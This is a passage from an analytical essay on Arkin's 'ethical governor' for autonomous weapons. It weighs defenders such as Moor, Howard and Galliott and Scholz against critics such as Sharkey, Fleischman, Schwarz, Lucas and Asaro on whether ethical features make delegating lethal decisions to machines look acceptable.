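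In the two groups together, 17 percent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants themselves, and troops with high levels of anger or heavy combat experience were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

The Army interpreted the findings more mildly. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) quotes the acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, who said that anger was a normal reaction to seeing friends killed and that good leadership had kept the troops from acting on such thoughts. She may well have been right about torture, but one in ten troops reported mistreating civilians.

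Some of the numbers are also uncertain. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 44 percent of the soldiers in the 2006 survey would have reported a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while Arkin's figure implies 55 percent. The reason for the difference is not obvious. By either figure, roughly half the soldiers would not commit to reporting a comrade for this.

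The survey is weak evidence for ethical weapons mainly because it hardly deals with killing. "Mistreatment" meant hitting or kicking someone, stealing, or needlessly damaging property. An ethical governor intervenes only when a robot is about to use lethal force, so it would have prevented none of this. Arkin calls the survey a benchmark, but it contains no rate of unlawful killing to compare with a robot's. He also cites an older study of Vietnam veterans, in which every man who had been in heavy combat, and a third of those in moderate combat, had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. This study is closer to the evidence he needs, but it counts witnesses together with killers.

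Arkin's best evidence may be a single case, a video of an Apache helicopter crew killing a wounded man. In his talk, he says the crew had shot at three men who were planting bombs beside a road. One of them crawled out from under a truck and collapsed, and a voice on the radio said he was wounded, which meant that the laws of war protected him from attack. Another voice told the gunner to hit him anyway, and the gunner killed him. Arkin has asked many audiences of military lawyers whether his robot should take that shot, and he says all but one of the lawyers answered no. A machine that refused would have saved the man, provided it could tell from the air that he was wounded.

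Premise 2 also includes the claim that training cannot solve the problem. Warner and colleagues tested this in an infantry brigade in Iraq, where officers led their troops through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion based on clips from films such as *Platoon*. Before the training, 13.6 percent of 397 soldiers said they had needlessly damaged private property. Three months after it, 5.0 percent of a separate sample of 421 said so. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36 to 59 percent. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the fighting may have eased between the surveys, which would matter because intense combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Even so, Arkin gives up on training rather quickly, given that it costs far less than a new class of weapon.

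### How much ethics to aim for

Arkin wants machines to have only as much morality as a particular mission requires, which he calls bounded morality. Moor argues more generally for something between full and merely implicit ethical agents. He thinks the first are too high a target, at least for now, and the second too low. His example is the growing use of "predator drones and battle bots" where civilians are present. He writes that as robots become more autonomous, people will have to give them more ethical capabilities, "like it or not".

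Moor does not think that a machine needs consciousness or free will to make ethical decisions well. A chess program plays well without being aware of the game, because it has the information it needs and processes it properly. He also thinks it matters little that nobody can blame or punish a robot, since people can repair or reprogram it. The objection he takes most seriously is that computers lack common sense. He answers that a robot might still do well enough in a limited set of situations, such as distributing aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, where the human effort was dangerously incompetent.

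This supports Arkin only up to a point. Chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, while soldiers hide and civilians turn up in unexpected places. A relief robot hands out something people want, and Moor does not argue that "well enough" is an acceptable standard for a robot that shoots. He claims that if people do arm robots, automatic responses like a cash machine's will not be enough, but he does not recommend arming them.

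### A check that leaves the choice with people

Galliott and Scholz disagree with Moor about implicit agents. They think that a simple built-in reflex is the form of machine ethics that weapons most need, and their argument for it does not mention how soldiers behave:

1. Guided weapons already in use sometimes strike protected people and places by mistake.
2. Existing software could recognize at least some of these, such as a building with a red cross on it.
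3. A component that can only cancel an attack cannot kill anyone whom the weapon would otherwise have spared.
4. So anyone who leaves such a component out owes an explanation.

Galliott and Scholz regard MinAI as a moral obligation. They think a full ethical governor goes beyond what duty requires and might even be wrong. They worry about fatal errors, and also that operators who leave hard decisions to a complex system will lose the ability to make them, so an army could not easily go back to human judgment if the system failed. Although Galliott and Scholz defend ethical weapons, their fears are similar to those of the critics.

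Premise 2 is fairly strong for painted emblems. One group of researchers altered stop signs so that an image classifier mistook every one for a speed limit sign. Galliott and Scholz reply with another group's experiment, in which a detector, software that must first find the sign in a wider scene, recognized the same signs every time. They still want more research, and they propose giving everyone access to the code and images so that engineers can test the software in realistic conditions and poorer countries can afford it. The premise is weaker for people who are surrendering, because they do not all look alike. It is weakest for some of the cases in the article's opening list, such as vehicles driven into crowds and shootings with stolen police handguns. A red-cross detector would be useless in those cases, and a handgun would need a different safeguard, such as a lock that recognizes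 its owner.

Premise 3 is logically true as long as people aim and fire the weapon exactly as they would have without the check.

### The hospital in Kunduz

The philosopher Don Howard, in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, accepts Arkin's standard and applies it to a real attack. In October 2015 US forces struck a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard thinks that a drone of Arkin's design, sent on the same mission, would not have fired. Its rules would normally have included the hospital's coordinates, and it would also have refused to attack any building with a red cross or red crescent on it. A person could have overridden the refusal, but only after a warning that the attack might be a war crime. (Howard attributes this to Arkin's ethical adaptor, though it is the governor that blocks attacks.)

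The comparison assumes that somebody enters the correct coordinates before the flight, or that the building has an emblem the drone can see. Even then, Kunduz would be a better argument for the check than for autonomy, because software that refuses to release a weapon over a listed hospital would work just as well on an aircraft with a human crew.

Howard also goes further than Arkin by supplementing the rules with machine learning, because he accepts the common objection that nobody can write a rule for every situation in battle. Following virtue ethics, which treats morality as trained character, he wants robots to acquire moral habits somewhat as children do. Arkin objects that such a robot could not reconstruct the reasons for its choices and that its operator could not reliably predict those choices. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too and often invent their reasons afterwards.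 This is a reasonable defence of learning machines in general, but it gives up part of what made the protection reply attractive. A component that can only block attacks is safe in a way that a robot with learned moral habits is not, because the robot may learn to permit attacks it should block.

Howard lists other possible gains from autonomous weapons, such as sparing drone operators psychological harm, protecting aid convoys, and making it easier to intervene against genocide. One of his students suggested that if remote warfare dehumanizes the operator, the remedy might be to remove the operator. Howard likes the point but doubts its premise, because drone crews often watch their targets for hours and suffer high rates of post-traumatic stress. All of these are reasons to use autonomous weapons more widely, which is a bigger claim than saying that an ethical check makes a given weapon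 safer.

### Replies to the charge of legitimizing delegation

In his 2013 paper, Arkin lists the objections he believes he can answer, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility for war crimes, a lower threshold for going to war, proliferation, and mission creep (the gradual spread of a weapon to unplanned uses). He does not list the worry that ethical features make delegation look acceptable, and his reply to it is scattered through his other arguments.

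Part of the case is that militaries delegated killing to machines long before machine ethics. Arkin cites the automatic guns on warships and the American CAPTOR sea mine, a decades-old weapon that launches a torpedo at a particular signature without human confirmation. Another part is Arkin's insistence that a human being, never the robot, must bear the responsibility. He would hold scientists, industrialists and policymakers accountable as well as commanders and soldiers. In *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) also tells fellow researchers that refusing military money does not absolve them, because someone will eventually put any valuable research into a military system.

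His most substantial answer is that armies should wait. In 2013 he backed the call by a United Nations expert, Christof Heyns, for a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. Two years later he supported a halt to both development and deployment, though evidently not to research, since he called for a robust research programme in the same article. He says he would not be averse to a ban if the weapons proved unable to reduce civilian deaths. He opposes a ban now because it would end the attempt to reduce those deaths before anyone knew whether it could work, and because he is not sure what a ban would prohibit.

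He would also limit how armies use the weapons once a moratorium ends. He suggests missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea. He wants the weapons used in wars between states, not in counterinsurgencies, where fighters and civilians mix. He thinks the weapons should work beside soldiers rather than replace them, partly because people need to keep seeing the horror of war, and that a human should be able to override the weapons.

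Someone who only wanted to make killing by machine respectable would probably not set all these conditions. But they are one engineer's conditions, and Arkin said in his Sydney talk that the world's militaries do not necessarily share them. One of his biggest worries was mission creep, because soldiers are clever at finding new uses for their equipment. An army could adopt the idea of an ethical robot and drop the conditions. The drones reported in Ukraine in 2026 were not introduced carefully and, as far as anyone has reported, had no ethical check.

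Galliott and Scholz answer more simply that people still choose the target with MinAI, so there is little delegation to legitimize. They accuse campaigners of reacting to speculative fears and of apparently wanting to ban all AI in weapons. But the letter they quote as evidence is an objection to machines deciding, in place of people, who lives and dies. A missile that flies at a target chosen by a person, and can only call off the strike, does not do this, so the campaigners could probably accept it without changing their position.

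Howard concedes that autonomous weapons are such an urgent matter because they delegate the decision to kill. He wants to control this delegation through Article 36 of Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Governments would agree on what each type of weapon must be able to distinguish. Britain's Brimstone missile, which can pick its own targets within a set area, would only need to tell tanks from passenger cars, while a robot sentry at a checkpoint would need to distinguish far more. Manufacturers would demonstrate these abilities in realistic tests, and states would file certificates with the United Nations or the Red Cross.

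He admits that existing reviews are sometimes perfunctory and that few states have certified that they conduct them regularly. Under his scheme each state would still certify its own weapons, so a government that wanted a weapon could cite an official certificate that the weapon met ethical standards, which is close to what critics fear.

### If states can stop these weapons

Arkin's argument mixes two comparisons. He compares a robot that has ethical limits with a human soldier and with a robot without them. Premise 1, that the weapons are coming anyway, matters mainly for the comparison between the two robots.

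Suppose, with invented numbers, that in every 1,000 attacks soldiers wrongly kill 20 civilians, a robot without a governor kills 50, and a robot with one kills 30. If armies will use robots regardless, the governor saves 20 lives. If a treaty could keep robots off the battlefield, using the governed robot instead of soldiers would kill 10 more civilians. To justify the robot without premise 1, Arkin would have to make it wrongly kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and nobody has measured either rate.

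Arkin is not certain of premise 1. In 2013 he called the weapons inevitable, "perhaps unless outlawed", but doubted that anyone could enforce a ban, noting that Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on the crossbow had little effect. In the 2017 paper for the United Nations he wrote that many experts considered the weapons inevitable and imminent, citing only his own book for this. In Sydney he granted that prohibition could prove the assumption wrong.

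In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote that a person still applied the lethal force for every armed robot then in use, and that the push to remove that person came from the plans of the US military and a few others. Since governments make these plans, they can also change them. The reports from Ukraine only partly support Arkin on this point, because a weapon can exist without becoming universal. Arkin includes anti-personnel mines among the autonomous weapons already in use. Most countries have banned them by treaty, though in 2017 China, Russia, the United States and 34 others had not joined. If a treaty on autonomous weapons went the same way, the governor would be most useful in the armies of countries that refused to sign, and those armies may be the least likely to install it.

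The premise matters most in *The Future of War*, where Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) go further than Arkin ever has. They assume that wars will continue and that governments will not stop developing autonomous weapons. Setting aside whether the technology can be made to work, they conclude that ethically programmed weapons should replace human soldiers altogether and that all other autonomous weapons should be prohibited. The assumption about governments is hard to reconcile with the prohibition. If governments cannot be stopped from building autonomous weapons, it is unclear why they would obey a treaty that allows only the ethical ones. Arkin's proposal has a milder version of the same problem, since confining robots to a few narrow missions would also take enforcement.

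Howard's argument relies less on the weapons being inevitable. His list of moral gains does not assume it, but his case for Article 36 reviews does assume that a ban is out of reach, because the major military powers have repeatedly said they will not support one. If they changed their minds, he would have to argue that reviews are better than a ban, not just more realistic. Moor's argument for giving armed robots ethics applies only if such robots exist. Even if they didn't, he would still think it worth working out how to do it, because programming a moral theory forces people to be clear about it.

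Only the MinAI version of the protection reply is unaffected. Even if every state gave up autonomous weapons, missiles would still be fired at targets that people had chosen, and some would still hit hospitals. The argument supports making those missiles safer, but it gives no reason to let a machine choose the target.

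## The case that ethical weapons make delegation look acceptable

The protection reply is about the moment when a weapon is ready to fire, while the legitimation worry is mostly about whether officials, lawyers and engineers decide, years earlier, to build it. Someone can accept that a governor would have spared the wounded man in the Apache video and still think that the promise of such a governor helps bring armed robots into use.

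Critics disagree about how ethical weapons make delegation look acceptable. Some blame the words roboticists use for their software, and others think the research helps people who want the weapons anyway to justify them. Still others say work on ethical weapons leads people to ask the wrong question. These complaints often appear together, but they depend on different facts, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

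### Words that promise too much

The complaint about words comes mainly from Sharkey, who borrows it from Drew McDermott, a professor of AI at Yale. McDermott noticed that programmers gave parts of their programs names, such as UNDERSTAND, that described what they hoped the code would do. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and warned that they would mislead many people, above all the programmer. He suggested renaming the routine something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood.

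Sharkey finds the same habit in Arkin's work. Arkin wrote that robots could perform more ethically than soldiers and be more humane in battle, not that people could use robots more ethically. A humane person feels kindness and mercy, so a reader who accepts that a robot is humane may assume that it has similar feelings. Sharkey calls such words "linguistic Trojan horses".

His main example is a care home whose owner saves money by turning down the heating in winter, until elderly residents develop hypothermia. The law then forces the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Sharkey doubts that anyone would call the thermostat ethical, or accuse it of behaving unethically if somebody changed the setting. People made the moral decision when they had it installed. He sees an armed robot in much the same way, because it also follows instructions people wrote in advance, though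 he grants that it is more complex.

Moor would probably disagree with Sharkey about the thermostat. A cash machine that limits withdrawals is an implicit ethical agent on Moor's scale, and a thermostat that keeps old people from freezing seems to be one too. Moor and Sharkey would describe the device the same way and differ only over whether to call it ethical. But Moor defined his terms, and Sharkey is worried about readers who hear the word "ethical" and never see a definition.

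Arkin's guilt variable is most like a thermostat, since both switch something off when a number reaches a limit. Sharkey thinks a name such as "weapons disabler" would have described the variable without the "Dostoevskian baggage". He holds that guilt requires at least knowing one's obligations and being able to bear responsibility for one's actions. Readers who accept the word "guilt" will more easily accept talk of the system's "internal affective state", and then Arkin's claim that a robot shows compassion if it strictly obeys the laws of war. Sharkey answers that he might as well call his refrigerator compassionate because it has never kept his children from food when they needed it.

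Less colourful terms, such as "proportionality", can mislead too. Sharkey separates the easy proportionality problem, choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage, from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all. If there are 200 children in a school near the target, software may find a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of all 200. It cannot determine whether the target is worth the lives of those 50 children. The governor deals with the easy problem when it searches for a weapon and a release position, but the people who filled in its table had to judge the hard one. Someone who hears only that a robot checks proportionality could easily suppose that it solves both.

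The rules the software obeys are only partly ethical. Sharkey and Suchman (2013), in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, quote the philosopher Peter Asaro, who points out that militaries write rules of engagement with politics, public relations and strategy in mind as well as the law. A governor that blocks an attack because the news coverage would embarrass the government is working as designed, but it is odd to call that restraint ethical.

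The best evidence that this vocabulary reaches policy debates is a small example from the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who argued against a ban on these weapons. They stated that leading roboticists were creating algorithms for distinction and proportionality. Sharkey notes that they cited only Arkin, whose software relies on other systems, not yet developed, to identify the target. Sharkey goes too far in saying that Arkin does no research on either principle, because the prototype does search for a less harmful attack. But he is right about distinction. Anderson and Waxman treated software that depends on information about targets as progress towards obtaining that information.

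*Controlling Command*, a more recent essay from the US National Defense University, takes a similar step. It insists that AI should complement human judgment, not replace it, but recommends authorizing systems for combat if they give clear, explainable reasoning for their actions. The governor could pass that test even when its sensors had misidentified the target, because its explanation would be just as clear.

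This worry holds only if officials take the words at face value, approve weapons partly because of them, and would be less willing to approve the same software under a plainer name. Sharkey does not show this. He writes that the impact on lawmakers is "not difficult to imagine", and most of his evidence that people humanize machines concerns soldiers. Some soldiers have taken bomb-disposal robots fishing. At a test range in Arizona in the 1990s, a colonel stopped the trial of a mine-clearing robot that lost a leg each time it stamped on a mine, because he felt the test was inhumane.

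These stories do not quite support Sharkey's remedy. The colonel sympathized with the robot even though nobody had told him it had a conscience, so better vocabulary may help less than Sharkey hopes. His sympathy also made him want to protect the robot, which is different from trusting it to kill. Researchers could easily test the effect of words directly by describing the same software to some officials as an "ethical governor" and to others as a "release filter", then asking both groups whether they would approve the weapon.

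The direct reply is that engineers can change a misleading word without removing the safeguard. If the governor had been renamed G0034, it would still have held fire at the simulated funeral. Defenders can also make their case without the misleading vocabulary. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, denies that the machines are morally autonomous in any sense and holds that they can malfunction or make mistakes but cannot commit war crimes. Arkin himself, in a German journal of military ethics, left open how well robots could follow the law without all the moral faculties of a human being.

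Opponents of the weapons use loaded words too. "Killer robot" suggests a machine with murderous intentions, just as "ethical robot" suggests one with a conscience. The introduction to *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a collection of essays, observes that the vague terms in this debate leave "wide gaps of meaning", which people fill from their imagination.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, objects to the word "governor", so replacing "ethical" would not satisfy him. He argues that the comparison with a steam engine overlooks a clash of interests. The engine's owner wants its governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may wreck itself, but an army that badly wants to destroy a target has no such interest in a constraint that protects that target. Arkin's design tries to deal with the problem by requiring two people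 to override a refusal, but both belong to the army that wants the target destroyed.

### An "ethical smoke-screen"

In *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (2015), Fleischman, a computer scientist at Villanova University, calls work on the ethical governor immoral and says it serves as an "ethical smoke-screen" to legitimize developing lethal autonomous weapons.

Fleischman starts from the military's promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person approves each attack. The writer P. W. Singer had noticed that when he raised this promise in serious discussions, people averted their eyes and changed the subject. Fleischman thinks they did so because the promise is hard to keep. An enemy can jam the link between a robot and its operator, and a robot that waits for permission may let soldiers die. The military also wants one person to control many robots, which people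 do badly. These pressures push armies towards letting the robots fire by themselves, and the governor is supposed to replace the human judgment that is lost.

Fleischman argues that ethical reasoning can't be built into a machine. He cites Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who conclude that a formal system of moral reasoning would need a complete description of every relevant rule and fact. He also cites Englert and colleagues, who construct an artificial case in which a robot provably cannot work out which of its two options is better, though one clearly is. Their proof uses the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can always tell whether another program will ever finish running. The proof is less damaging than it sounds, because there is no reason to think that a soldier could solve the same puzzle, and a weapon that cannot reach an answer can hold fire.

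Fleischman suggests one possible motive for funding the governor if it is a fantasy. It may let researchers who know that their work is destructive soothe their consciences with the belief that they are going to save lives. Bellaby (2021) worries about a related effect on users, the illusion that a machine has relieved them of responsibility.

Fleischman argues that the debate about feasibility misses the main point, because a governor that worked would be worse than one that failed. Weapons that make it easier to go to war, he writes, "reduce killing in retail by making more likely killing in wholesale". He quotes Robert E. Lee's remark that it is good that war is so horrible, or people would grow fond of it. He thinks that if armies exchanged only automated blows that everyone could justify, war would become a permanent and justified condition of human life.

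For Fleischman's argument to hold, a governor would have to lead to enough extra wars to outweigh the civilian deaths it prevents in each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country fights four wars in a generation and wrongly kills 1,000 civilians in each, and that a governor would halve the deaths per war. If the governor also led the country to fight nine wars, the total would rise from 4,000 to 4,500. But most of the temptation that Fleischman describes comes from sparing one's own soldiers, which a robot without a governor does equally well. He can blame the governor only for wars that doubts about the robot's conduct would otherwise have prevented, and he gives no example of one.

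His longest example is the Cuban missile crisis. He says Kennedy and Khrushchev stepped back because both understood the horror of war and knew they would be remembered for the outcome. This is a good argument against letting software decide whether to start a war, but nobody has proposed using the governor for that.

Fleischman draws most on Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and became one of his field's sharpest critics. In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that some uses of computers were "simply obscene" and should disgust any civilized person. Among these he included every project that would substitute a computer for a human function involving "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love".

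Killing in war seems an unlikely candidate for this category, but Fleischman includes it because, he says, officers learn that enemies who risk death at each other's hands are bound by mutual respect, and that this respect forbids letting a machine decide to take a life. He also takes from Weizenbaum a distinction between deciding, which a machine can do by computing an answer, and choosing, which only a person can do. Improving the governor would therefore not help, because the fault lies in substituting a machine for a person. This objection would stand even if the word "ethical" had never deceived anyone, so it has to be defended separately from the smoke-screen charge.

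Fleischman concludes that engineers and scientists have a duty to condemn such projects and refuse to take part. His model is David Parnas, a software engineer who in 1985 withdrew from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles.

The smoke-screen charge depends on two claims, that the governor was far from working and that hope for one kept weapons programmes going by reducing resistance to them. Arkin's own caveats about target recognition support the first claim. Fleischman offers no case for the second, and spends much of the article on his opponents' characters instead. He accuses Arkin of "unctuous hypocrisy" and presents quotations from Arkin and others as the proceedings of an academy on Laputa, the island of absent-minded scholars in *Gulliver's Travels*.

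Sharkey, who also wants a ban, calls Arkin's concern about soldiers' conduct "well meaning", and that seems the better reading of his motives. In his own defence, Arkin has called the present toll on civilians "utterly and wholly unacceptable", and he supported a halt to deployment. If a ministry used his work to defend a weapon he would have opposed, that would not show he had been insincere. But his sincerity answers only the accusation about motives, because honest research can make delegation look acceptable just as cynical research can.

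Parnas declined to help build a weapon system, but an engineer who declines to build a governor is withholding a restraint on a weapon that others may build anyway. The makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone evidently did not need ethical software to justify using it. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, thinks the drone's treatment of all fuel canisters as targets likely amounts to a war crime.

But if the drone's makers would have ignored an ethical governor anyway, engineers' refusal to build one did not make the people of Zaporizhzhia any less safe. Refusal matters in armies that care enough about the law to install a governor, and those armies are also the most likely to hesitate to use the weapon without one. If such an army would use it regardless, refusal takes a safeguard away from civilians, but if the army would hold back, Fleischman's advice to refuse keeps the weapon off the battlefield.

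An article from NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, considers a simpler defence of refusal. If using autonomous weapons were wrong in every context, they would belong with chemical weapons, and the US government should work for a ban instead of developing them. Nobody thinks chemists have a duty to make nerve gas more humane. The article's objection is that no one really knows whether autonomous weapons are inherently evil.

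Refusal also works differently when people act together. In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban, and Suchman (2015), in *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, explained why she had signed it. An effective ban would stop the weapons as well as the ethical reasoning built into them, which no engineer can do by resigning.

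### Asking how instead of whether

The political theorist Elke Schwarz, of Queen Mary University of London, raises an objection that would hold even if every roboticist spoke carefully and meant well. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) notes that after a decade or more of scholarship on the ethics of military AI, attention still goes to designing responsible technology and turning its requirements into policy. She considers this work important, but it mostly concerns compliance with the laws of war, and not everything lawful is ethical. She would rather people stopped asking how to make instruments of violence legally compliant and asked whether what they are doing now will lead to a more violent future. She warns that rallying around an elastic phrase such as "responsible AI" could hollow out ethical thinking about these weapons.

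In her earlier paper *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) argues that when people treat ethics as calculation, they focus on problems that can be solved. Engineers can make estimates of civilian deaths more accurate, but no one can compute how enemies should live together once the fighting ends, so that question gets less attention. People then discuss weapons as if the weapons "carry within themselves their own justification".

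She illustrates this with a panel at a 2024 AI conference in Washington. The speakers predicted that future wars would be devastating, but also precise and humane because of AI weapons. They argued that responsible powers therefore had to acquire these weapons to deter irresponsible powers. The head of a company that makes targeting AI told the audience that "we're the peace activists".

Schwarz, in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, applies the criticism to Arkin's governor. The operator's screen shows whether the software has granted or denied permission to fire, with a tab for more information, such as a ban on damaging cultural property. She points out that the screen would not show that the system had wrongly identified a disarming combatant as a legitimate target, or that someone had set the limit on civilian deaths too high. An operator attacking a target of the highest importance, for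 which the prototype's table set no such limit, would see only that the governor had granted permission.

Bloomfield and Vurdubakis argue in *Mors ex Machina* that Western governments increasingly describe war as humanitarian and their weapons as precise. Civilian deaths then start to look like an organizational problem that better management or technology could fix, rather than an inevitable part of war, which makes an ethical robot the obvious solution. They compare this robot to the hero of an Italo Calvino story, an empty suit of armour that follows the code of chivalry perfectly.

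They support this with Hudson and colleagues' figures on American drone strikes in northern Pakistan. Between 2002 and 2004 the strikes killed five or six people for each high-value target. The figure rose to 66 in 2008–9 and 147 in 2009–10, while officials went on speaking of precision. This shows that humanitarian language can accompany rising deaths per target, but not that the language caused the rise. The campaign may have widened to lower-ranking fighters, which would raise the ratio without making each strike less accurate. People also controlled these drones, so the figures are at best a precedent for what might happen with ethical software.

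Arkin counts a robot's freedom from fear and anger as an advantage. Renic and Schwarz deny that calm, systematic killing is morally better, and point out that it has marked some of the darkest episodes in human history. Arkin could fairly answer that those killings broke every rule in his governor. But that answer depends on who writes the rules, and a state planning a massacre would write rules that allowed it.

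Schwarz is right about displacement only if attention is scarce enough that work on compliance takes people, money or time away from asking whether the weapons make the world more violent. Some writing fits her description closely. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione and Castro (2026) call the military integration of AI inevitable and ask how armed forces can carry it out while preserving ethical judgment and legal accountability, not whether they should.

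Other military writing fits this argument less well. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence institute, warns that ethical conduct in war "cannot be reduced to technical compliance". In 2012 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board objected to treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality, because this distracted from designing suitable rules of engagement. Schwarz also fears distraction, but she wants less attention to compliance and the board wanted more. Arkin's governor may even have drawn attention to Schwarz's question. Sharkey, Fleischman, Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, and Schwarz herself all used it to argue about war in general, and without it some of them might have written about something else.

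One reply to Schwarz is that people can ask both questions, and civilians under fire need an answer to the narrower one now. The laws of war deliberately separate how an army fights from whether it should be fighting, so that the rules protect people on both sides. If work on compliance were a distraction, much of the Red Cross's work would be too. Schwarz partly answers this by saying that nobody intended these laws as a checklist to satisfy or optimize. That is a reason to distrust a governor that turns proportionality into a table, but a much weaker reason to object to MinAI, which would call off a strike if it detected an unexpected red cross and leave the rest of the judgment to people. MinAI would raise her problem only if officials began to treat the red-cross detector as proof that the whole attack was ethical.

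## Two views on which the machine's ethics is beside the point

Arkin and his critics disagree about the value of an ethical governor. Other writers think the answer matters very little, for opposite reasons. Some regard an autonomous weapon as a tool, which has to be reliable and lawful but cannot be ethical or unethical. Others hold that people must not let a machine decide whether to kill, however well it behaves.

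### Weapons as tools

In September 2013 George Lucas, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, gave a talk on whether a machine can have a conscience. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can a machine have a conscience?*, his answer was a definite no. He preferred to ask whether engineers could design a robot that complied with the laws of war and the demands of morality, and answered "maybe". Viodi's *Robot Morality* (2013), another account of the talk, presents him as more confident that they could.

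Lucas thinks morality belongs to the whole system of people and machines, so the robot needs no conscience of its own. As with Sharkey's thermostat, the moral questions are about people. For a hospital pump that limits drug doses, the questions are whether the doctor prescribed the right drug, the nurse typed in the right dose, and the manufacturer tested the limit.

Lucas also objects to using the human soldier as a benchmark. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, credits him with an early version of this argument. An army could not excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies usually kill three. The same objection applies to Arkin's comparison with self-driving cars, since no regulator would accept faulty brakes on the ground that drunk drivers crash more often. The argument is strong for faults that engineers could have fixed but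 weaker for errors that remain after they have done all they reasonably can.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was blunter in its July 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. The report has one paragraph on robot ethics, which cites Arkin's book. The board called the debate theoretically interesting but thought it had had "unfortunate consequences", mainly by distracting people from writing suitable rules of engagement. It wanted them to concentrate on operational morality, which it described as the professional ethics of designing, deploying and handling robots. It complained that many companies and programme managers seemed to treat autonomy as exempt from these responsibilities. The board's warning is only an informed opinion, since it gave no example of a programme that had neglected its rules of engagement because of the ethics debate.

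FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) quotes the board's advice that the Pentagon should "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". The board used "autonomy" to mean automating a particular function within programmed limits, so a conscience seems unnecessary.

St Amant, Brewer and Fields, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, argue in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (2018) that a robot is not a moral agent because it does not care about anything. They still want robots to avoid acts that people would consider immoral. Their findings are not an official Army position. They compare today's robots to an imagined man called John, who knows right from wrong and behaves like a model citizen but is incapable of caring. People would worry about having John around, and punishing him might change his behaviour, but he would not mind the punishment.

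They also doubt that anyone could work out which robot to blame. A robot suspected of doing something terrible might be an exact copy of the guilty one, the same machine with newer software, or one that does most of its thinking on distant servers. When engineers find a fault, they repair every copy. That is sensible maintenance, but if the robots were moral agents, it would mean correcting some of them for things they had never done. This argument seems weaker than the one about caring. An army could make robots easier to identify by giving each one a serial number and freezing its software, but this would not make them care.

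So they trace responsibility back to people. In their main example, a driverless truck in a military convoy in Iraq has a couple of seconds to react when a young man steps into the road. He may be trying to stop the convoy for an ambush, or he may be crossing. If the truck hits him because it failed to detect him in ordinary conditions, the people who set up the operation are accountable. The designers share the blame if they did not tell the commander about the limits of the truck's sensors. If a sudden dust storm hid him, perhaps nobody is accountable.

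St Amant and colleagues quote with approval Arkin's remark that the robot is "off the hook regarding responsibility". Arkin and those who regard weapons as tools therefore agree about who is responsible for a killing, and they could agree about most of the software too. They disagree about what standard the weapon has to meet and whether it makes sense to call it "ethical".

### Keeping the constraints and dropping the label

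The obvious recommendation is to keep the constraints and stop calling them ethical. The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), already read somewhat like this, in that it placed duties on people. It required those who authorize, direct or operate the weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. It also required an interface that trained operators could readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

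Dropping the label "ethical" would largely satisfy Sharkey, since nobody would think a "release filter" capable of mercy. It might also prompt better questions. An official who is told that a drone recognizes 95 percent of ambulances, and not just that it is ethical, can ask what happens to the other 5 percent.

Calling a weapon "reliable" and "lawful" instead of "ethical" would not answer Schwarz's objection. She thinks such words crowd out the question of whether to build the weapon at all, and a ministry could use them to win approval just as easily. Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, raised a related objection in the Huffington Post. She agreed that machines cannot bear blame, and noted that nobody says a car has wronged them by breaking down on the way to work. But she read the Defense Science Board's report as the Pentagon's attempt to avoid questions of morality and responsibility.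 On her account, the Pentagon could avoid those questions by keeping ethics out of the machine just as well as by claiming to have built it in.

The board wrote that the debate about machine morality "increases distrust and acceptance of unmanned systems", presumably meaning that it hinders acceptance. If the board is right, talk of ethical robots made people more nervous about them, which is the opposite of what critics fear, and gave a Pentagon that wanted more robots a reason to drop such talk. The board cited no survey, and the critics have none that contradicts it. Dropping the label would remove a misleading word, but it might not make anyone more reluctant to use the weapons.

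### Asaro's duty not to delegate

Peter Asaro would insist on a human decision even if a machine's record were better than any soldier's. He founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with Sharkey, Sparrow and Jürgen Altmann, and in 2012 he argued that people have a duty not to delegate the authority to start lethal force to an automated process. He reasons that killing in war is arbitrary, and therefore illegitimate, unless a responsible person considers the life at stake before taking it. A general can pass this authority to a captain, and the captain to a private, because each can bear the duty that comes with it, and whoever passes it on must still supervise. A robot cannot bear that duty, so nobody can give it the authority.

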